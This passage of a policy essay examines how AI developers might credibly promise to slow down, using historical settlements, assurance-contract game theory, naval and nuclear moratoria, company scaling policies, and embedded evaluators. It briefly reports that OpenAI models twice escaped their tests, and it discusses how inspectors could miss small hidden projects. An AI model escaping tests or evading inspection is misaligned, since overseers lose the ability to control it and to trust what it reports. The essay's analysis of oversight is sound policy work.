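| Soviet Union, 1962 | American forces were ready to attack Cuba | A promise not to invade, and removal of the Jupiters | It could claim to have saved Cuba |
| United States, 1968 | North Korea held 82 Americans | The crew's freedom | Woodward's disavowal |
| China, 2001 | Relations with a new American president were at risk | A meeting about the collision | Its own translation of the letter |
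| Iran, 1988 | It was losing battles and running out of means to fight | An end to Iraqi attacks | It accepted a UN text, not an Iraqi demand |
| Argentina, 1982 (refused) | A British fleet was approaching | Talks with no promised result | An interim administration that Britain would not run alone |

Even where a face-saving device came just before a settlement, something else had usually changed as well. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times that adding the word "very" had broken the Hainan stalemate. But Johnson recalls that the talks had virtually stopped while China's president, Jiang Zemin, was touring Latin America, and resumed around the day he returned. In the *Pueblo* talks, the new offer came with a deadline and the prospect of a Nixon administration. Some historians of the Cuban crisis think Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw when he learned of the secret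 offer on Turkey. If they are right, the offer made his retreat more comfortable but did not cause it.

These crises are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. People who write about off-ramps look for dramatic successes and tend to overlook disputes in which one side offered an off-ramp and the other ignored it, as well as leaders who retreated without one. A fair test would compare crises of similar severity with and without an off-ramp, and a handful of well-known episodes can't provide that comparison.

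Secrecy distorts the sample further, because the participants decide what historians find out. If 10 of 20 secret offers work, and the participants later reveal eight of the successes, because they are proud of them, but only two of the failures, historians will conclude that secret offers work 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The bias could also run the other way, since historians never learn about successes that stay secret.

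The evidence doesn't establish how often off-ramps work, but it gives a better idea of their limits. Iran ignored a decent formula until it was losing, and Argentina refused several that left its main demand unmet. Neither case suggests that clever wording would stop a developer that expects to win the race.

### What a listed company could copy

Companies could easily imitate Powell's early choice of the word "accident." A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can describe it as a problem any developer might have, before critics settle on negligence as the explanation. The "modernization" of the Jupiters suggests that a company could also pair a delay with a replacement, though the replacement has to be real. Polaris submarines were better than Jupiters, and investors would want evidence that postponing a model had, for example, made room for security work that customers value.

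Companies already have an accepted equivalent of the *Pueblo* document. American firms often settle with a regulator without admitting wrongdoing, which lets them accept a restriction while disputing the blame. A developer could similarly accept a regulator's waiting period and say openly that it disagrees with the reasons. But it could not sign a promise to slow down and disown it in the same hour, as Woodward did with the *Pueblo* document, because the promise has to last for months and rivals would rely on it.

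Giving different audiences different versions of the same promise would also be dangerous for a developer. Its investors, employees and regulators read the same announcements, so if it told regulators that a delay was a major sacrifice and told investors that it was trivial, somebody would soon compare the two statements. Securities law also forbids a listed company to mislead its shareholders.

Companies should not copy the secret side deal in the Cuban settlement. Only a few careful officials were keeping the secret, but people still guessed it. Henry Kissinger found in January 1963 that "almost everyone" in Italy's leadership believed there had been a trade, according to the Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. During the Hainan crisis, Johnson briefed about 35 senators in a secure room on the outline of the letter. Within minutes of returning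 to his office, he learned that the senator who had warned everyone against leaks was discussing the negotiations on the radio. An AI company would need far more people than that to keep quiet, and some of them will later work for its competitors.

Khrushchev could also expect to learn whether the Jupiters had left Turkey. A developer can't easily check on a rival's internal delay, and it couldn't bring in an outside evaluator or complain publicly about cheating without revealing the deal.

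Secrecy would also increase the antitrust risk. Robert Kennedy protected himself by refusing to keep a letter. An executive who did the same would have no written commitment to hold the rival to, and a prosecutor could present the missing letter as evidence that both companies knew the agreement was illegal.

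## Can developers promise to slow down if their rivals do?

A developer that can't risk a secret deal can publicly offer to slow down if its rivals do. Such a conditional commitment suits a company that fears losing its competitive position, because the company gives up nothing until its rivals do too. The offer also saves face, because a chief executive can make it without admitting that her next model is late, and rivals who refuse have to explain why.

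For the promise to work, it has to settle five things:

- the parties, meaning which developers must join before anyone has to act
- the condition, such as each of them agreeing to wait 60 days before using a new model for research
- the proof that each developer is doing what it agreed to do
- the start date, which should be the same for everyone, so that nobody slows down while others are still deciding
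- the exit, meaning when the promise ends and what frees a developer from it early

Economists call this kind of promise an assurance contract. It commits someone to contribute to a shared goal only if enough others make the same promise. Crowdfunding websites often work this way, charging a project's backers only if pledges reach the target.

### Why signing can be safe

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two developers get 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Suppose each can sign a binding contract to slow down that takes effect only when both have signed.

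| | If the rival signs | If the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer signs | 3 (both slow) | 1 (both race) |
| Developer refuses | 1 (both race) | 1 (both race) |

Signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better if the rival also signs. The developer can't get 0, because it never has to slow down alone, or 4, because its rival never slows down alone either.

This depends on the contract being binding. Once it has started, a developer that secretly races gets 4 until its rival finds out. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, the contract lasts a year, and the rival goes back to racing as soon as it detects cheating. A developer that keeps its word gets 36 over the year. One that is caught cheating after three months gets 12 for those months and 9 for the rest, a total of 21. Cheating yields more only if the developer can hide it for more than eight months, or in general for more than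 two thirds of the time remaining. The temptation to cheat therefore grows as a fixed end date approaches. If a few hidden months were enough to win a permanent lead, the cheater would keep getting 4 after its rival found out, and only a heavy penalty would deter it.

How strong the penalties must be depends on how attractive it is to race alone. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns against assuming that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country that rushes to build superintelligence while its competitor holds back runs a 50% risk of human extinction, compared with 10% if neither rushes. If the country values extinction at 0, a surviving world that it leads at 1, and one in which it shares power at *s*, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9*s*. Restraint is better whenever *s* is above about 0.56.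 A company with such preferences would want to keep its promise as long as its rival did, so it would need reassurance about its rival more than penalties. Carlsmith adds that some players may not believe in the danger at all, and they would race whatever anyone else did.

### Why two out of three is a risky threshold

If a contract among three developers needs every signature, each developer has a veto, so the organizers might prefer to start once two have signed. Suppose each developer gets 3 if all three slow down and 1 if all three race. If only two slow down, they get 2 each, because the danger falls a little, while the third gets 4.

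If both of the others sign, a developer gets 3 by joining them and 4 by staying out. Signing helps it only if exactly one of the others signs, because its signature then starts the slowdown and it gets 2 instead of 1. Each developer therefore hopes that the other two will sign without it. If they decide independently and none has an advantage over the others, the stable outcome is for each to sign with a probability of two thirds. There is then a 26% chance that fewer than two sign and the race continues, even though all three would rather slow down together. If slowing down beside an unrestrained rival is worth 0, as in the two-developer game, signing never makes a developer better off and the contract will probably fail.

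A contract that needs all three signatures removes this temptation, because a developer that refuses to sign gets 1 instead of 3. But it fails if even one developer thinks the danger is imaginary. The organizers would then have to require fewer signatures and make staying out less attractive, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that had not joined.

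### What refunds and bonuses do in experiments

In a typical threshold experiment, each member of a group receives some money and can keep it or put it toward a shared project. The project pays everyone if contributions reach a target. People may hold back because they fear losing their contribution if the project fails, or because they hope others will fund it without them. Refunding contributions when the project fails removes that fear, but people can still hope to benefit without contributing.

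In 1989, Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker compared groups whose members lost their contributions if the group missed its target with groups whose members got the money back. Refunds generally increased contributions and helped groups reach the target, but some groups still failed because members tried to get away with giving a little less than their share.

A developer can't recover a quarter lost to slowing down, so it has to protect itself by not slowing down until everyone has signed the agreement. It can also do slightly less than its share, for example by agreeing to wait before using any "new model" and then calling its next model an update.

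In 2000, Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks analyzed earlier threshold experiments together with new ones of their own, and found that people contributed more when the project had a higher "step return". The step return is the project's total value to the group divided by the contributions it needs, so a project that needs contributions of 50 and is worth 100 to the group has a step return of 2. For developers, the step return depends on how dangerous they think an unrestrained race would be. An executive who thinks catastrophe very unlikely sees little benefit in a joint slowdown. New evidence of danger might change that, but a well-drafted contract won't.

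Even with a refund, a developer that expects its rival to refuse has no reason to sign, since it gets 1 either way. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed paying signers a bonus if the contract fails. With a bonus of 0.5, signing is worth 1.5 if the rival refuses and 3 if the rival signs, while refusing is worth 1 in both cases, so signing is better whatever the rival does. If both developers see this, both sign, and the sponsor never has to pay. In later laboratory tests, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that such bonuses helped groups fund their projects.

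A government might offer such a bonus cheaply, for instance by favoring companies for public contracts if they signed an agreement that failed. In this example the bonus must stay below 2. Otherwise a developer that had signed would do better if the agreement failed, and it might quietly encourage its rival to refuse.

In these experiments the researchers held the money and carried out the contract, so nobody could sign and then cheat. The results are useful evidence about whether people will sign, but not about whether a company would keep a promise that nobody can enforce. Governments have made many such promises to each other.

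### Battleships

In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany. If Germany did not build the three large warships it was expected to begin the next year, Britain would not build the five it planned to build in response. The offer was clear, and both sides could check compliance because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Churchill repeated the idea in 1913.

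Germany rejected Churchill's proposal for a year without new ships. Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word that such arrangements were possible only between allies. The pause would have preserved Britain's lead, and German officials also worried about idle shipyards. Churchill lost little by asking, since a refusal made it easier to defend his shipbuilding budget to members of his party who wanted to spend less. The leading AI developer would be in a similar position if it proposed that everyone freeze, and the company in second place would have reason to refuse because a freeze would keep it behind.

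The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 achieved the pause in battleship building that Churchill had failed to secure. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many battleships and, with a few exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years. They also fixed the relative sizes of their battleship fleets. Britain and the United States could each eventually keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty took effect only when all five had ratified it, in August 1923. It ran until at least the end of 1936, and a country that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice.

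Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. All five governments were also short of money or faced voters tired of paying for warships. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, so the others had good reason to accept limits while it was still offering them.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships held until the treaty lapsed in December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. Meanwhile, the navies competed in building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. An agreement that limited only pre-training would be open to the same evasion, because developers can also improve their models through later stages of training.

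### Nuclear weapons

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year once talks on a test ban began, if the Soviet Union also stopped. Britain joined the offer. The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviets exploded two more bombs in the first days of November before they stopped. Eisenhower said that this freed the United States from its promise, but he kept to it anyway. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

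Their promises grew looser over that time. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but said it would give notice first. Khrushchev had said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It tested dozens more within about two months, including the largest in history. The Soviets had evidently been preparing for some time, while the Americans needed until the following April to restart tests in the atmosphere.

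The side that broke the moratorium gained a head start because it could prepare in secret. A developer could do the same by using a pause in training to design its next run and assemble the computers for it. When the pause ended, the developer would be ahead of any rival that had kept to the spirit of the agreement.

Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In June 1963 he nevertheless announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect most such explosions from outside each other's territory, so they didn't need inspectors. They also gave up less than they would have under a full ban, because they could keep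 testing underground, which they did for decades.

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged conditional promises in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and he asked the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons from service without negotiating a treaty or agreeing on inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its part.

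Bush had little further use for many of these weapons, and he worried about who would control the Soviet ones as the Soviet Union fell apart. Each government therefore benefited from its own cuts as well as from the other's. Developers that wanted better security for their own sake could trade security measures in the same way, but a delay that loses customers is harder to exchange on trust.

### An offer that nobody took up

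In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. It offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately". The EU kept the offer open through the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference and for some years afterwards, but never decided that others had met the condition.

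The EU itself decided what counted as comparable and adequate, so members that opposed deeper cuts could always argue that others hadn't done enough. The extra ten percentage points were also too small a reward to change policy in Washington or Beijing. EU emissions in 2020 were about 30% below the 1990 level, helped by the pandemic, so the deeper cut was less of a sacrifice than its opponents had feared. The unconditional part of the promise did more to shape European law than the conditional part.

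These cases suggest that clear wording is not enough, since Churchill's offer was clearer than Bush's. The promises that held longest covered things that rivals could see and left the parties in positions they could accept. AI developers do not yet have either of these advantages.

### Anthropic's promise to slow down if others do

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. The Institute wrote that if systems existed for checking what other developers did, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

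The words "We expect" make the statement a forecast, not a commitment. It has no effect until somebody builds the checking systems, which the institute said it would help to do. It doesn't name the other developers, so a single company in another country could prevent the condition from ever being met. It also doesn't specify the size of the slowdown. The condition requires the others to be slowing down already, so if every developer published the same sentence, each would be waiting for the rest. An assurance contract avoids this by having everyone sign before anyone slows down.

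The institute knew what the statement was missing, because the same essay notes that a credible pause needs a trigger, an end and an adjudicator. Lawyers may also have had a reason to keep the statement vague. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the features that would make a joint pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for defection, are also what an antitrust plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

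OpenAI made its willingness to slow down depend on a different condition. In a post the following week, Altman and the company's chief scientist called for an international organization that could make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. No such organization existed, so OpenAI could support the proposal without slowing down.

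A promise to slow down also needs a baseline. The independent evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A company that had doubled its pace could cut it by a quarter and still be moving 50% faster than before. A slowdown is also hard to prove. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers speed up. A rival might need the same kind of evidence to believe that Anthropic had slowed down.

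### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise, one that did not depend on its rivals. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

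The replacement sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they are as follows:

1. Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
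2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
3. A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and one way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In a filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. The policy also covers models that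 Anthropic will "imminently develop", so these commitments may already be relevant.

Anthropic's policy probably doesn't require a delay yet, because it doesn't oblige the company to wait when the race is close and a rival is careless. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence of a safe lead. It would also struggle to show that every close competitor has the risk contained, since OpenAI's models have escaped from their tests twice.

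Anthropic left this gap on purpose. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. That makes sense for a company worried about its position. But it also means that one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the careful ones, so the promise is weakest when the industry may be most dangerous.

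Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic does not have to publish a change until the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and two of those revisions changed the definition of the research threshold. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

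Anthropic's written promises have not reliably predicted what it does. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pre-training. Its policy allowed this, because Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought fit.

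### Promises to loosen safeguards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have conditional clauses that work in the other direction. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy for handling dangerous capabilities that it revised in April 2025, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

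The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer. The company wrote that whether it adopts the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some safeguards do much less good if only one company uses them.

These clauses protect OpenAI and Google from bearing the burden of safeguards alone, which may have made it easier for them to adopt the safeguards in the first place, but they give nobody else a reason to be careful. New British battleships were a danger to Germany, so a threat to resume building them if Germany did could have deterred it. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI would mostly endanger the public, and a careless competitor might even welcome them because it would look less careless by comparison.

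Unconditional steps have sometimes brought a faster response. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September without waiting for anyone, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman also hinted at a pact among the companies in an interview that Oreskovic (2026) described in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. Letting evaluators in is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model, so this shows only that Osgood's advice to begin with a modest step can work between these two companies. About a week earlier, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws had asked for more, urging the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

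### A pledge by researchers

Employees could also make conditional promises. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that, unlike the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, would commit its signers to stop work. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier developer made the same pledge. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests including seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

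The organizers would first survey researchers to find out what version, if any, they would accept. If enough were interested, a website would verify each signer's job and show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. It would publish the signers' names only if every company reached *N*, so a researcher who signed a pledge that failed would not have publicly defied her employer.

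Requiring *N* signatures at every company makes failure likely. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80% chance of reaching *N*, all seven would succeed only 21% of the time. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise the chance of success to 33%, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a long halt would achieve little without them.

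Signers would also take a personal risk. Someone on an H-1B visa, for example, would have about 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. The proposal has no completely safe way to confirm where people work without alerting their employers. It would also let people revoke the pledge if their circumstances changed, which is humane, but many might do so just as the count approached *N* and a walkout became likely. The longer the organizers take, the less a walkout would slow a company whose models do much of its research.

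### How specific and enforceable are the promises?

Each promise in the table gets one specificity point for each of the five parts (parties, condition, proof, start and exit) that it states clearly enough for an outsider to apply. It gets one enforceability point if somebody other than the promiser decides whether others have met the condition, another if the promiser can't withdraw at will, and a third if breaking the promise carries a stated penalty. The table includes the Washington treaty for comparison.

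| Promise | Specificity (out of 5) | Enforceability (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute's statement | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | 2 (parties, start) | 0 |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases | 1 (condition) | 0 |
| Google DeepMind's clause | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers' pledge, as proposed | 3 (parties, proof, start) | 1 (the website counts the signatures) |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | 5 | 1 (two years' notice to leave) |

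The researchers' pledge would score 5 for specificity once somebody filled in *N* and *K*. The treaty's low score for enforceability is more surprising, given how long it lasted. It set no penalty for cheating, but a country that saw its rival building a forbidden battleship would have had time to build one too. A rival's training run is much harder to see and may take only months, so AI developers can't count on having time to respond and would need stronger enforcement than the navies had.

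Specific wording is easier to write. Anthropic could, for example, promise to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days once OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta had published the same promise. The longer wait could begin on the first day of the following month and last for a year, unless an embedded evaluator reported that one of the five companies had broken the promise. This promise would score 5 for specificity. It would also earn a point for enforceability, because the evaluators would decide whether a rival had broken it, and Anthropic could not use suspicion alone as an excuse to speed up.

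## Can an outside body take the decision to slow down?

A developer could go further and let evaluators or a regulator decide when it slows down. Its chief executive would then tell investors "we were required to" instead of "we chose to". Suppose one new model in five is disappointing, and a company delays every disappointing model and, for safety reasons, one good model in ten. Out of 100 models, it would delay 20 disappointing ones and 8 good ones, so an investor who hears of a voluntary delay should think it 71% likely that the model is disappointing. If the law makes every company wait 60 days, investors learn nothing about the model from the wait and should still put that likelihood at 20%.

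An order aimed at one company is more awkward than a delay that applies to every company, because investors learn that an official found something wrong. Failing a test for dangerous capabilities does at least show that the model is powerful. Drug companies face both kinds of delay. In the United States, they generally have to wait 30 days before first testing a new drug on people, and investors don't treat that wait as a bad sign. But if the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold, the company's shares often fall.

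A developer that uses an outside body's order as cover for slowing down gives up control over when it stops and restarts. It has to show outsiders information it would rather keep private, and it earns less credit from safety-minded staff than it would for a voluntary delay. Competitors may also overtake it if the order binds only one company.

The excuse is also less convincing from a company that asked for the order. Amodei has publicly called for a mandatory wait, so he could hardly tell investors that Congress had forced one on him. He could still tell them that his competitors have to wait too, and investors would probably care more about that.

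### Leaders who borrow someone else's authority

Governments have long used outsiders as political cover. In a 2006 study, the political scientists Todd Allee and Paul Huth examined how governments tried to settle territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995. Leaders were more likely to go to a court or an arbitrator, rather than negotiate concessions themselves, when they faced strong opposition at home or their public cared a lot about the land. This is the pattern one would expect if leaders wanted a judge to take the blame. Libya, for example, had fought Chad for years over the Aouzou Strip. The International Court of Justice awarded the strip to Chad in February 1994, and Libyan troops had left by the end of May.

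Allee and Huth's results concern when leaders choose courts, and don't establish that the public forgives them afterwards. A ruling also does little if the leader in power doesn't want to obey it. In 1971, Argentina and Chile agreed to let arbitrators decide who owned three islands near the Beagle Channel. The arbitrators gave the islands to Chile in 1977, but by then Argentina had a different government, which rejected the award and came close to war with Chile in 1978. A developer's next chief executive might likewise reject the ruling of a panel that her predecessor had accepted, unless a contract or a law binds the company.

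James Vreeland, another political scientist, found leaders using the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as cover for unpopular economic policy. Governments usually go to the IMF because they need a loan, but Vreeland argued that some also want the conditions that come with it. Uruguay signed an agreement in 1990 although it had comfortable foreign reserves. Its president could then warn opponents that rejecting his reforms meant defying the IMF as well.

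An outside body can provide political cover even if the policy is bad. In 2000, Adam Przeworski and James Vreeland estimated that IMF programs slowed economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, after adjusting for the tendency of countries in trouble to sign up. Vreeland also found that workers' share of national income fell. A government whose supporters own businesses might accept slower growth in return for a larger share going to owners, and critics suspect AI companies of a similar motive when the companies ask for rules.

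Mediators seem to provide only temporary cover. Kyle Beardsley found in 2008 that mediation made parties to an international crisis more likely to reach a formal agreement, but also more likely to have another crisis in the long run. He explained that mediators can push parties into terms they would not otherwise accept, and that this influence fades once the mediators turn to other things. The laboratory studies in which students conceded more readily to a mediator could not have detected this problem, because they ended once the students made a deal.

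A slowdown that a president brokered at a single summit could fall apart in the way Beardsley describes. A regulator with a permanent staff and a legal mandate would still be there the next year, so his finding is a weaker objection to using one.

### From a failed test to a restart

An outside decision is easier to accept if everyone knows beforehand what will prompt it. Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 that a failed test should stop work on similar models at every frontier developer. Their scheme has five steps:

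1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back its release. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already on the market, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a third party, and pause their own work on similar models.
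4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one it failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the voluntary version, only public pressure makes a developer stop. In a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with each other. Under a mutual auditor, each developer signs a contract with the same outside organization. In the last version, the law requires the pause. The table's last column gives what a developer could honestly tell its investors.

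| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends | What the developer can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody | Each developer | "We chose to stop" |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | "We are keeping a contract" |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | "Our auditor told us to stop" |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | "The law made us stop" |

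Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor for the near term because it is stricter than a voluntary pause and quicker to set up than a law. It may also raise fewer antitrust problems than a contract between competitors. But a developer can break its contract with the auditor and pay the damages, which might cost it less than losing the lead. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing, partly because no other version gives an elected government a say.

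The proposal doesn't specify how dangerous a capability must be before work has to stop, or which models count as similar. Developers would fight hardest over these questions, since a wide definition of "similar" could halt the industry and a narrow one might stop only the model that failed.

Testing mistakes would matter more if every failed test stopped several companies. Suppose four developers each test three models a year, one model in 20 is dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also fails 5% of the safe ones. About 1.1 models would fail each year, and slightly more than half of those failures would be false alarms. Each developer would have to pause about once a year, three-quarters of the time because of another developer's model. These pauses would give developers whose models passed an excellent excuse to slow down, but they would soon tire of stopping for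 false alarms.

If a pause began only after a model had also failed a second, independent test with the same error rates, fewer than 6% of pauses would be false alarms. But requiring both failures would raise the share of dangerous models missed from 10% to 19%, so the developer whose model failed the first test should probably stop immediately while the others wait for the second result.

### Evaluators inside the company

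An outside body can't make these decisions well if it sees only what a company chooses to show it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe how their employer, METR, worked with Anthropic under earlier terms. METR relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but METR had no right to prevent it from doing so.

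The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September are supposed to see much more. They would check a company's safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace.

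*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR is allowed to tell readers when it has done so and whether the findings depend on the redacted material. METR used that right in its November study of Anthropic's pace.

METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. METR may have had nothing to do with that decision, but its review at least made the decision harder to put off.

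Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks all year to read internal reports and question staff. A bank can't send the examiners away, and the regulators can order it to stop a risky practice. METR can't give Anthropic orders, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has.

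Bank examiners can publish less than METR, because the law keeps most of their findings about individual banks secret. Secrecy suits a bank, since rumors can cause a run on it, but a secret finding would not reassure a rival developer that is deciding whether to slow down too. An outside body that took the decision would need both a bank regulator's power to give orders and METR's freedom to publish.

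### What evaluators could verify, and what they could miss

Large training runs are the easiest to check because each uses many chips for weeks and leaves records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which inspectors would work on site, question employees, and have read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. AI companies already keep most of these records, so the inspectors would mainly need permission to read them. Choussat and Khoja designed the scheme for American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies, but it would work just as well between competitors in one country.

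Inspectors could also verify Anthropic's 14-day wait by checking which model had handled each research job. They would find it harder to tell whether the safety work allowed during the wait had made the model more capable. Alaga and Schuett give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training and can make the model both safer and more useful.

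Small violations would be easier to hide than a whole training run. If inspectors reviewed a random 2% of a company's computing jobs and recognized a forbidden job half the time, they would have a 63% chance of catching a project spread over 100 jobs, but only a 10% chance of catching one spread over 10. Starting with the largest jobs, as Choussat and Khoja suggest, would improve the odds of catching a big project but do little to help catch a small one.

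Six inspectors can't read the records of a company with thousands of employees, so they would need AI to do much of the reading. Choussat and Khoja would let them use either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones. The company's own agents seem a poor choice if the inspection is partly meant to check whether the company's models can be trusted.

Inspectors inside a company would not see a project run elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the computers that companies declare, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This should expose a very large secret data center, but a developer that rented a modest number of chips through a partner might escape notice. Even inspectors on the premises can look in the wrong place: federal examiners had offices at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London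 office lost about $6 billion.

Evaluators would find a general promise to move more slowly the hardest to verify. METR had unusually good access when it studied Anthropic's pace, yet much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. If they could not agree on how much the company had sped up, they would struggle to confirm that it had slowed by a quarter.

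A fixed wait is therefore a better promise to make to an evaluator than a percentage. The evaluator only has to check whether the new model did capabilities research in its first 14 days, and the answer reveals no trade secrets, so the company has little reason to redact it. The evaluator still could not tell what will happen after the wait. Researchers can save up ideas and smaller experiments, and Alaga and Schuett warn that these could combine into a sudden jump when full-scale training resumes.

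### The White House accord

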